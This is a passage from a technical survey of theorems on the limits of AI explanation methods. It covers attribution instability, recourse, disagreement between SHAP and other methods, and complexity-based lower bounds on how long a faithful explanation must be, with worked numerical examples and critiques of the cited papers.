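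The function $t^2$ is about as simple as a nonlinear function can be. It has no hidden bumps, and its gradient changes slowly, so the bounds that make a gradient informative don't remove the conflict. The conflict arises because some people must move in one direction, others must move in the opposite direction, and those in between could move in either. Fokkema and colleagues expect this in most models people use, including linear models with one added quadratic feature.

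With a single feature, a continuous attribution can succeed exactly when some users can be sent left and the rest right so that the two groups never touch. This can become easier when users are able to change the feature less. If the background's brightness could change by only 0.25, nobody with $t$ between −0.05 and 0.05 could get the photo accepted, so the score could pass through zero there without misleading anyone.

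Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity before recourse, which seems right. The jump at $t = 0$ is correct because the nearest acceptable photo switches sides there. But they warn against dismissing such jumps as rare. The jumps may occupy almost none of the input space, but every user near one has a very similar user who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases this affects all users.

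One suggested way around the theorem is to restrict the model so that the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The nearest acceptable input is then unique and moves continuously with $x_0$. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but the photo website doesn't, because its acceptable backgrounds form two separate groups.

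The explanation could also be more abstract. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected photo, although the user still has to work out how to do it. Or the explanation could list all the options instead of one. At $t = 0.05$ it would offer both "lighter" and "darker", and at $t = 0.2$ only "lighter". The list still changes abruptly at $t = 0.1$, where "darker" drops out, but users with nearly identical photos always have at least one option in common.

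### Scores that drift while the model stays the same

An explanation can give features different scores at two inputs even when the model behaves identically around both. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, study piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks. Within one linear piece, each feature has the same effect per unit, so one might want its score to stay the same. A complete attribution can't keep every score constant unless the piece is flat, because the sum of the scores has to change whenever the output does.

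Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 4 |
| $(4, 4)$ | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the piece where $x_1$ has three times the effect of $x_2$, yet $x_2$ ranks first at $(1.5, 1.5)$. The path from the baseline to that input runs mostly through the other piece, where $x_2$ has the larger effect. The ranking therefore depends on how far the input is from the baseline.

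Srinivas and Fleuret prove the conflict for a broader requirement than completeness, which is that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. They argue that the conflict arises because a linear function of $d$ features has $d$ weights and a constant, while an attribution has only $d$ scores. Their remedy is to score the constants inside the network as well, so that the scores account for the whole output and stay the same within each piece. For the function that climbs to 1 and then stays flat, this method gives the input no credit at the input 2 and gives all of it to one of the internal constants. That may help an engineer, but a loan applicant could probably do little with it.

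### Does a smoother model give steadier scores?

A smoother model limits how much some explanations can change between nearby inputs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a version of SHAP that sets missing features to zero. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, the list of $d$ SHAP scores changes by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ per unit. With 100 features and $L = 1$, two inputs 0.01 apart have lists of scores that differ by at most 0.2.

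They also prove a version for models that are smooth for most pairs of nearby inputs but not all. The explanation's guarantee can then be weaker than the model's, because SHAP also evaluates the model on inputs with some features set to zero, where the model may be less smooth. In their experiments, smoother models gave more similar explanations to nearby inputs.

The result is only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that every steep model has unstable scores. Stable scores aren't necessarily useful either. SmoothGrad's score of $2t$ for the photo is stable, but it fails exactly where either direction would work for the user. Complexity matters more for how many such places there are. The function $t^2$ has one place where the best direction reverses, while a function with a thousand hills and valleys can have a thousand or more.

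### Models that differ only in their training run

Retraining a model can also change its explanations, even when the inputs stay the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads study global rankings, which order features by their average absolute SHAP value (or a similar score) over many inputs. Their theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which holds when nearly equally accurate models rank the same features in opposite orders. Under this assumption, no ranking can at once agree with every model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order.

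The proof is short. Suppose one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking stays the same after retraining, it also puts income first for the second model, which contradicts that model's scores.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, and the proof is short because that property already contains most of the conflict. The theorem applies in practice only if trained models have the property, and Lean can't determine whether a particular bank's models do.

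Equally accurate linear models can rank two strongly correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose the true risk score is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. A model with weights 1.2 and 0.8 differs from $x_1 + x_2$ by $0.2(x_1 - x_2)$. Because the two features are almost equal, this adds only 0.0016 to the average squared error, compared with a variance of 3.96 for $x_1 + x_2$. A model with weights 0.8 and 1.2 is exactly as accurate, but it ranks the features in the opposite order.

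If the true weights are equal, the order of the estimated weights is random even without correlation. Correlation extends the problem to features whose true weights differ. In a linear model with correlation $\rho$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ training examples, the difference between the two estimated weights has a variance of about $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$. Suppose the true weights are 1.1 and 1, the noise variance is 1 and there are 1,000 examples. The estimated weights are then in the wrong order about 1% of the time if the features are uncorrelated, and about 38% of the time if their correlation is 0.98.

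Caraker and colleagues found similar reversals on a standard breast cancer dataset. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. On data from the lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, again because the features differed clearly in importance. The paper's abstract calls ranking correlated features a coin flip, but its results show that this is true only if the features are also about equally important.

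Some of the instability in the cancer experiment came from changes in the data, because each run also split the patients differently into training and test sets. Caraker and colleagues call a pair unstable if its order flips more than 10% of the time. With the split held fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

They then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each, and found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 52 datasets (68%). They consider this a conservative estimate, since 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But a dataset counts if it has even one such pair, and large datasets have thousands of pairs. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The survey therefore shows that some instability is common, but not that most rankings are mostly wrong.

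#### Is complexity to blame?

Explanations can differ between models even when the underlying relationship is linear and the features are uncorrelated. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features and trained five types of model on them, all with low error. All five ranked the top two features correctly, but two reversed the order of the two least important, whose true average Shapley values were 24 and 25. The experiment mainly shows that features of nearly equal importance are easy to swap. Li concludes that the divergence can only grow for more complex relationships, but the experiment doesn't test this.

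The evidence is mixed on whether explanations of more complex models change more when the model is retrained. On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Caraker and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternatives that are almost as accurate, but part of the difference may come from the noisier method they used to compute the networks' SHAP values. When they varied XGBoost's settings on eight datasets, rankings were unstable on four datasets with deep trees and on six with shallow trees that learned quickly. Eight datasets are too few to settle the question, but instability clearly doesn't simply increase with tree depth.

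Their evidence for language models is only preliminary. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times and ranked the words in test sentences by how much attention the model paid to them. About 15% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad". The rankings use attention weights, not SHAP values, so the theorem as they apply it to tabular data doesn't cover this example.

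#### From global rankings to one person's explanation

Retraining can also change the local explanation that a person affected by a decision wants. In the linear example, suppose an applicant has a value of −2 on the first feature and −1.9 on the second. The model with weights 1.2 and 0.8 gives her SHAP scores of −2.4 and −1.52, and the model with the weights reversed gives her −1.6 and −2.28. The main reason for her refusal therefore depends on which model the training run produced. Caraker and colleagues simulated this with 25 models and five correlated income features. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43% got a different main reason from at least one of the models.

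They also argue that local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over people smooths out some of the variation between models. They are right about how much the scores vary, but whether two features swap places also depends on the gap between their scores, and the argument assumes that averaging leaves this gap unchanged. Suppose a model relies on income for younger applicants and on savings for older ones, to about the same extent. The global ranking could then flip with every retraining while each applicant's ranking stayed the same. A stable global ranking doesn't guarantee stable local ones either, so a bank that gives local explanations should test their stability directly.

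#### Averaging over models and reporting ties

The theorem allows a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered. Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models with different random seeds, averaging each feature's scores across them, and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 19% to 4%.

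Features that differ only slightly need more models. For the two measures of cell size in the cancer data, the reversal rate was still 30% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. The zero probably means little, because the experiment had only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same ones. The paper's formula suggests that this pair would need about 120 models to get the rate down to 5%.

Averaging also makes the ranking describe what the training procedure tends to produce, rather than the single model that made the decision about the applicant. If that model relies entirely on her income, telling her that income and debt are tied could lead her to pay off a debt the model ignores. For someone choosing which measurements to study in a new experiment, though, the tie is more useful. Caraker and colleagues suggest that anyone debugging a deployed model should also report that model's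 own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

Retraining can also undermine recourse in a way that averaging over random seeds doesn't address. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if many applicants follow the bank's advice, they change the data the bank uses to train its next model. The new model may then reject applicants who did exactly what the old one required.

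### Different methods and different random seeds

Even when the input and the model are fixed, the explanation depends on the method. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they encountered it in their day-to-day work. The example of the rejected photo shows that a quadratic function is enough to cause it.

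One response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much the methods disagree when they train a model. This could be useful if it makes the model easier to explain. But as the experiment on GPT-2 showed, methods can agree and still be wrong, so a developer who removes the disagreement might also lose a useful warning. A company that wants to mislead can also choose the method whose explanation it prefers.

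Methods also differ in how much their rankings change when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues compared SHAP with permutation importance, a global method that shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs. On the cancer data, 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. They conclude that the data cause the instability, because 97% of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. That figure is weak evidence, since 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance. The correlation between the two methods' reversal rates is more informative. It was 0.46, which suggests that the data and the choice of method each explain part of the instability.

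Some methods give different results each time they run because they estimate their scores from random samples. To measure this, Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. With 50 background examples, which stand in for missing features, 11% of pairs were unstable, and with 200 the share fell to 4%. When they trained 20 different networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, so in this experiment the explanation method's random seed mattered far less than the training run's. Instability from sampling is also the easiest kind to fix, since it shrinks with more computation.

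More samples don't help, however, if the model behaves differently around nearby inputs. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, estimate an explanation's uncertainty from both sources. In their example of the second, two patients have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. If the boundary between diagnoses is jagged, cholesterol may have the largest gradient for one patient and sodium for the other.

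The method measures how winding the boundary is near the two patients. It finds the length $\ell$ of the shortest path along the boundary between two boundary points and gives them a similarity of $e^{-a\ell}$, where $a$ is a constant. With $a = 1$, two points 1 unit apart on a straight boundary have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds so much that the path between them has length 3, the similarity is only 0.05. For inputs away from the boundary, the method averages these similarities, giving more weight to boundary points close to each input. A statistical model then uses the similarities to estimate how much the explanations of other inputs reveal about the explanation of a given input, and assigns higher uncertainty when they reveal less.

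Hill and colleagues prove that if a boundary consists of flat pieces, bending one of them lowers the similarity between any two inputs, so a more complex boundary raises the estimated uncertainty. This link is partly by design, because they chose the similarity measure expecting explanations to differ more across a winding boundary. The theorem confirms that the measure reflects this expectation, but it does not show that actual explanations always do. The estimate also takes the trained model as given, so it leaves out changes caused by retraining. For example, retraining a linear model with two correlated features can reverse the ranking of the two features, even though the model's boundary is straight.

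## How long a fully faithful explanation has to be

An explanation that determined the model's output at every input would avoid many of these failures. Two models with different behaviour could never share it, and nobody would have to guess what the model does at nearby inputs. A network's code and weights already form such an explanation, since anyone who has them can compute all its outputs, but nobody can read billions of weights. To find out whether a much shorter explanation could also determine every output, we need a measure of how short a description can be.

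### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A program that prints it needs only a loop and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits to write. A short program can also compute the first million digits of π, even though they look random.

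Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program that short. A record of 1,000 coin tosses therefore almost certainly has a complexity of about 1,000 bits.

The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program in one language runs in another if you add a translator, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the program. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compression software such as gzip gives an upper limit on it, but can miss patterns, such as the rule that generates the digits of π.

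The conditional complexity $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ given $x$ as input. If $y$ is $x$ written backwards, $C(y \mid x)$ is tiny, even if both strings are random. If $x$ is a question and $y$ its answer, $C(y \mid x)$ measures the information in the answer that no amount of computation could extract from the question.

### An explanation as part of a program

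In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) use conditional complexity to prove that four conditions can't all hold: a complex environment, a model that performs well, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness. They treat a model as a rule that assigns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ to each output $y$ given an input $x$. This definition covers language models and image generators.

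An environment is complex if the right outputs have a high conditional complexity on average. A model performs well if it gives the right outputs high probability, which makes their code length, $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, short. An output with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. An explanation is completely faithful if a program fixed in advance can use it to compute the model's probabilities to any precision. The theorem requires this only at the one input $x$, so it covers local explanations. Suzuki and Wang assume only that people can't understand something too long to read, and don't define what makes an explanation interpretable.

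The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints the output. The program uses the explanation to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output $y$, with length equal to its probability $Q(y \mid x)$. A binary fraction inside a segment identifies that segment's output. Shorter segments need more digits, but $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ digits plus a few extra are always enough. The program finds the segment that contains the fraction and prints $y$.

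The explanation, the fraction and a fixed decoder therefore form a program that prints $y$ from $x$. It can't be shorter than the shortest such program, so

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + |e| + 2\log_2(|e|+1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) - c,$$

where $|e|$ is the length of the explanation in bits. The logarithm of $|e|$ pays for marking where the explanation ends, and the constant $c$ covers the decoder and the program that interprets the explanation. The same inequality holds on average over all inputs and outputs.

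Suppose the right output has a complexity of 8,000 bits given the input, and the model's code length for it is 3,000 bits. The explanation has to supply the other 5,000 bits, minus about 25 for the logarithmic term and minus the constant. If the model predicted the output less well, with a code length of 7,000 bits, an explanation of about 1,000 bits might be enough.

If the inequality rules out every short explanation, it also rules out long repetitive ones, such as "01" written a million times, which can be easy to understand despite their length. This is because, as Suzuki and Wang point out, a repetitive explanation always has a short equivalent, in this case the instruction to write "01" a million times.

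### How much the bound demands

An explanation of 5,000 bits isn't very long. At 7 bits per character, it would take about 710 characters, or one paragraph. Ordinary English carries less information per character, but even at one bit per character, the explanation would take about five minutes to read.

The bound for a single output can never be much longer than the output itself, because a program can simply contain the text it prints. Suzuki and Wang support their case with an estimate that someone reading non-stop would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a language model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 56 billion bits in total, would take 14 years to read. The weights are therefore an unreadable explanation, but the theorem doesn't show that the shortest faithful explanation of any one output is anywhere near as long.

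If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, "it gives this answer with probability 1" is a completely faithful explanation of its output at $x_0$ in Suzuki and Wang's local sense. This explanation would be trivial in the framework of Günther and colleagues because it only repeats the prediction, and it gives no information about the model's behaviour at any other input.

The bound on the length of a single explanation is uninformative when the output is yes or no. One short program prints "yes" and another prints "no", so the conditional complexity is at most a small constant, whatever the input and however complicated the model. Since the inequality also contains an unspecified constant, it doesn't require the explanation to have any length. The bound therefore doesn't help with loan decisions or many of the other classifications that people want explained.

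The same proof gives a stronger bound if the explanation is global, meaning that it determines the model's probabilities at every input. We can then treat the data of 10,000 loan applicants as one input and the list of correct decisions as one output. If the list has a complexity of 8,000 bits given the data, and the model's code length for the whole list is 3,000 bits, a global explanation needs about 5,000 bits. This requirement can grow with more applicants, as long as the complexity of the correct decisions increases by more than the model's code length does.

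#### Random-looking outputs

A complex output doesn't necessarily need a long explanation. Suppose a model's task is to produce 8,000 random bits, and it gives every string of that length the same probability. "Every string is equally likely" is then a short and completely faithful explanation. A typical output has a complexity of about 8,000 bits, but its code length under the model is also 8,000 bits, so the explanation doesn't have to supply any further information.

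This is an extreme case of a general limit on the bound. The entropy of an environment is the shortest average code length that any model can achieve in it. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that the average complexity of the outputs is at least the entropy, and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the probability distribution, up to a constant. Since the model's average code length is at least the entropy, the minimum explanation length that the bound requires is, on average, at most the complexity of the environment's distribution, however random the outputs look.

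Suzuki and Wang give an example showing that the coding cost need not account for all the complexity. Their environment has a single input, and the right output is always the same incompressible string. The entropy is zero because the output never varies, but if the string has 8,000 bits, the complexity is about 8,000. A model that has memorised the string has a coding cost of zero, so an explanation of the model needs about 8,000 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, similarly note that a source that sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, but each message can be as complex as you like.

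The example proves that the bound can require a long explanation, but only because the environment contains a random string. Real tasks probably mix the two cases. A model has to memorise a telephone number, and an explanation would have to contain it, while a free choice between two equally good wordings adds to the coding cost. Whether language models meet the theorem's conditions depends on the proportions, and Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing their complexity measure in practice.

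### What approximate explanations give up

The theorem requires the explanation to reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, which can make the explanation very long. Suppose a distribution has a short description, and we move a tiny amount of its probability from one output to another that is a very long random string. An exact description of the new distribution has to identify that string, so it can be arbitrarily long. Yet the old distribution predicts the outputs almost as well as the new one. Suzuki and Wang use this example to show why they measure the complexity of the outputs and not of the distribution. It also shows how much shorter an approximate explanation can be. If a model computed the new distribution, the old one would be a short and nearly perfect explanation of the model.

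An approximate explanation that still gives every output a probability is itself a model, so the inequality applies to it, with its own code length for the right outputs. In the 8,000-bit example, the model's probabilities encode the right outputs in 3,000 bits, but those of a 1,000-bit explanation can't encode them in much less than 7,000. Shortening the explanation by 4,000 bits therefore makes this encoding at least about 4,000 bits longer, because the predictions are worse.

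How much a longer code length matters depends on what the explanation fails to predict. Suppose a model gives medical advice, and an explanation predicts the recommended drug but not the wording. Its code length may be far longer than the model's, but a doctor would lose little by relying on it. An explanation that predicted the wording but not the drug could have a code length close to the model's and still be useless.

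Other explanations don't assign probabilities to the model's outputs. "The model never recommends surgery for children" may be true and important, but nobody could use it to reconstruct the model's answers, so the proof doesn't apply. Gradients, SHAP scores, anchors and counterfactuals are also partial in this way. Suzuki and Wang take their theorem to justify such methods, and recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular partial explanation is good. Gradients and SHAP scores, for example, fall outside the theorem but are still fully uninformative on rich classes.

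### Explanations simpler than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of the model instead of the environment. An explanation here is any function $g$ that approximates the model $f$, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if $g$ is simpler than $f$ by more than a constant, the two must differ at some input. If they agreed everywhere, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ would be just as simple.

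Unlike Suzuki and Wang's local bound, this result covers yes-or-no models, but it guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model. Suppose a bank's model grants a loan to everyone who earns more than £40,000, except one customer whose random 1,000-bit identifier appears in the code. The rule without the exception is about 1,000 bits simpler than the model and is wrong only about that customer.

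To get a larger error, Rao considers functions chosen at random. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million inputs, so a random yes-or-no function takes about a million bits to describe. Rao's counting argument shows that any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states the theorem for explanations of almost the full million bits, but that version is false. An explanation that lists the outputs for 60% of the inputs and gives "no" for the rest would take about 630,000 bits and be wrong on only about 20% of inputs.

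Trained models, however, are not random functions. If a function's outputs were random, a model trained on some of them could predict the others no better than chance.

Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. But the proof shows only that a much simpler explanation has some error, not that the error is more than negligible. The bank's rule shows how small the error can be. For a model that outputs a continuous score, Rao's lower limit on the error is the smallest possible difference between two scores, which is zero.

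#### Local and global explanations

Rao also compares local and global explanations of functions with a Lipschitz bound. A global explanation can divide the input space into a grid and list one output for each cell. With features that range from 0 to 1, a Lipschitz bound of 1 and an allowed error of at most 0.1, the grid needs 64 cells for two features and about a trillion for ten.

This shows that a long explanation is enough, but not that it is necessary. Rao states a matching lower limit on length for every function with a Lipschitz bound. A constant function is a counterexample, since a single number explains it perfectly.

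A different counting argument shows that many of these functions need long explanations. We can divide the ten-dimensional space into $4^{10}$ cells, about a million, and place in each a small cone of height 0.125 and slope 1 that points either up or down. Every combination of ups and downs gives a function with a Lipschitz bound of 1. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 at the tip of at least one cone, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such functions, so most of them need an explanation of about a million bits.

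Real data may allow shorter explanations, because they often fill only a small part of the input space. Rao shows that if the data have 1,000 features but lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the length of the grid explanation grows as it would for a function with ten features.

Rao claims that a local explanation, which covers only inputs within a distance $r$ of $x_0$, can be much shorter, and that its length grows only with the logarithm of $r$. The proof works when $r$ is so small that the output can't change by more than the permitted error. In the example, this means a distance of at most 0.1, and the explanation is then the output at $x_0$. Someone who knows the Lipschitz bound could infer this from the prediction alone.

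For larger distances, Rao divides the region into small balls and describes a program that looks up the output for each, but does not count the bits needed to store those outputs. Explaining a region that contains 1,000 of the cones takes about 1,000 bits for most combinations. Local explanations can be much shorter than global ones because they cover less, but their length still grows quickly as the region gets larger.

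### When a small tree is enough

Under Kolmogorov complexity, any program counts as an explanation, even one nobody could follow. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) accept only decision trees built from a fixed class of simple questions, and measure an explanation's length by the tree's depth. Each tree is a global explanation of a yes-or-no model and must agree with the model on all but a chosen share of the data.

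Suppose a model with two features classifies points inside a circle of radius 1 as positive and points outside it as negative. A decision tree that splits only on the first feature gives the same output for all points with the same value of that feature, so it approximates the model poorly on some data distributions.

If the tree's splits can test which side of any straight line a point is on, the tree can reach any accuracy on any distribution. But no fixed depth is enough for all distributions, because the data may be concentrated ever closer to the circle, and the closer it is, the more lines the tree needs.

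If the data always leave a gap around the circle, a fixed depth is enough. For example, if no data lie between radius 1 and radius 1.1, a regular octagon drawn around the circle fits in the gap, so eight questions separate "yes" from "no" without error. A gap of 0.01 requires 23 questions.

Bressan and colleagues prove that these are the only possibilities, provided the class of questions has a finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexibly it can sort points. Suppose a formula limits the depth using only the accuracy, and holds for every distribution once the permitted error is small enough. Then a single depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution. This rules out a case where the required depth keeps growing with accuracy according to such a formula, for example from 10 at 90% to 100 at 99%.

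The proof starts from a much weaker requirement, that trees of some fixed depth be right slightly more often than a coin toss. Suppose that for every distribution some tree of depth 3 is right 60% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that, for any finite set of inputs, such trees can be drawn at random so that each has at least a 60% chance of being right at each input. With enough trees drawn this way, the majority vote is right at every input in the set, and the number needed doesn't depend on the data or the desired accuracy. If it takes 101 trees, attaching them end to end gives a single tree of depth 303 that computes the vote. A large enough finite set then approximates the whole distribution.

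If no fixed depth meets the weak requirement, then for every depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth meets it. Bressan and colleagues mix these distributions into a single one, on which the required depth grows faster than any proposed formula.

A tree of fixed depth can still be too large to read. Following a single decision through a tree of depth 303 can take 303 questions, and the whole tree could have up to $2^{303}$ endpoints. The tree may also have to change with the data and the desired accuracy, though the limit on its depth stays the same.

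The result also shows how much the length depends on the language of the explanation. "Closer than 1 to the centre" is a short description of the circle, but a tree may need arbitrarily many questions if each is about a straight line. If the questions could be about whether a point is inside a given circle, one would be enough. So a complicated network can have a small tree if the available questions suit what the network computes. Suzuki and Wang object that trees can't shorten an explanation by reusing parts of it, as a program can with subroutines. Their own measure allows reuse, but the shortest explanation under it could be a program that takes too long to run in practice.

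### Finding a short explanation

Even when a short exact explanation exists, finding it may be infeasible, a problem that Bressan and colleagues leave aside. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews earlier results showing that finding the smallest set of features whose values guarantee a prediction is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. Requiring only that the features make the prediction likely doesn't always help, because fixing another feature can make it less likely. Suppose a model says "yes" unless $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and all four inputs are equally likely. At $(1,1)$ the chance of "yes" is 75% with nothing fixed, 50% once $x_1$ is fixed, and 100% once both are. An algorithm that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore stop too early. Bassan and colleagues prove that, averaged over all inputs, fixing another feature never lowers the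 chance of getting the same prediction. For a fixed dataset, an efficient algorithm can therefore find a global set of features from which none can be dropped, even for a neural network, while the corresponding local problem remains NP-hard.

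## Which assumptions the theorems depend on

The theorems have different proofs, but people who conclude from them that a local explanation tells its recipient nothing reliable are using roughly the same argument each time. It has five premises:

1. The function class is rich, so it contains altered versions of the model that have the same output and explanation at $x_0$ but behave differently elsewhere.
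2. The recipient knows only that the model belongs to this class and what it outputs at $x_0$.
3. Only certainty counts. An explanation has to make some possibility impossible, and a way of reading explanations has to work even for the worst function in the class.
4. The explanation arrives alone, without further facts about the model.
5. The recipient wants to know how the model behaves at other inputs.

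The negative results of Günther and colleagues and Bilodeau and colleagues depend on all five assumptions. Other theorems depend on fewer, so some of the objections to these two results don't apply to them. Fokkema and colleagues proved that recourse and continuity conflict. This conflict already occurs for the function $t^2$, even when the user knows that function completely. But it depends on requiring the attribution to help every user, because the continuous score $2t$ fails only for photos whose background exactly matches the person.

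Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads don't assume an ignorant recipient either. They assume only that the ranking must agree with every model a training run might produce. Suzuki and Wang's lower limit on the length of an explanation holds on average and can concern $x_0$ alone. Its most demanding assumption is that the explanation reproduces the model's probabilities exactly.

### Every real model has limited complexity

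Günther and colleagues assume rich classes of functions, with no limit on how small an altered region can be. Bilodeau and colleagues make the much weaker assumption that the class contains functions that show the local behaviour in question and consist of two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood. A small ReLU network can compute such functions, so this assumption is hard to deny for neural networks.

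The stronger version is false of every deployed model, because a computer has to store the model. Suppose the recipient knows that the bank's model fits into a one-megabyte file (8 million bits) and knows how the bank runs the file. Then at most about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ functions are possible. This class is finite, and on a finite class almost any explanation that eliminates a function is informative. Suppose an eliminated function differs from each remaining one on some region of positive probability. Since only finitely many functions remain, a large enough sample can include an input from each of these regions, and then no remaining function matches the eliminated one on the whole sample. But the sample might need as many inputs as there are functions.

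Rejecting the premise is therefore easy, but it may not help the recipient at all, because informativeness is yes-or-no. To prove that a weak counterfactual is informative for decision trees of depth $K$, Günther and colleagues use all $2^K$ endpoints of the tree, which takes a sample of at least $2^K - 1$ inputs. No smaller sample works, because a tree can then give $x_0$, the counterfactual and each sampled input its own endpoint, so every pattern of outputs is still possible. At depth 5, the counterfactual can rule out a pattern on 31 other applicants, but at depth 30 it rules out nothing on any sample of fewer than a billion. The proofs for SHAP and anchors also need more than about $2^K$ inputs, though smaller samples might be enough for those methods.

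Gradients are informative under any curvature bound $\beta$, but a loose bound supports forecasts only very close to $x_0$. At distance $r$, the error of a linear forecast is at most $\beta r^2/2$. To keep the error below 0.01, the recipient can go as far as

$$r = \sqrt{0.02/\beta},$$

which is 0.1 for $\beta = 2$ and 0.001 for $\beta = 20{,}000$. If incomes from £0 to £100,000 correspond to values from 0 to 1, these distances are £10,000 and £100. The true error may be much smaller than the limit, but the recipient can't tell that from $\beta$.

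With many features, even a distance of 0.1 is smaller than it sounds. In an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.001 moves the input by 0.1. That change is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Similarly, if ten features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, only about one person in four billion is within 0.1 of a given applicant. The definition requires only that this probability be positive, so the gradient still counts as informative.

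### What the recipient knows, and what she is told

Günther and colleagues stress that a bound on complexity helps only if the recipient knows about it. Suppose a bank uses a tree of depth 5 but doesn't tell applicants. The same counterfactual is then informative to the bank's developers but not to the applicant who receives it. The bank could change this by adding a line that states the tree's depth.

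The premise that the recipient knows only the model's class is partly a matter of definition, because the class can be narrowed to reflect anything she is sure of. However, it can't be narrowed by knowledge that is merely probable. If most banks use shallow trees, the applicant has good reason to expect one, but every deep tree remains in the class.

A provider can also send other facts with the explanation, such as a limit on how fast the gradient changes within some radius of $x_0$. The radius and the limit alone rule out some patterns, such as scores that zigzag between close neighbours, and the gradient gives the direction in which scores rise.

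For a ReLU network, the provider can compute such a radius cheaply. Near $x_0$, the value $z_i$ that enters the $i$-th ReLU unit is a linear function of the features, and the unit switches on or off where $z_i = 0$. The whole network is therefore exactly linear up to the distance

$$\min_i \frac{|z_i(x_0)|}{\|\nabla z_i(x_0)\|}.$$

Within this radius, the gradient predicts every output exactly. But one unit with $z_i = 0.002$ and a gradient of length 2 is enough to reduce the radius to 0.001, and a large network has many units.

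The radius is a claim about the model at other inputs, and an applicant who can't run the model has to trust it. Still, a specific claim like this is more useful to her than a better presentation of the gradient. Günther and colleagues point out that presenting an explanation differently can't add information it lacks.

### Certainty and probability

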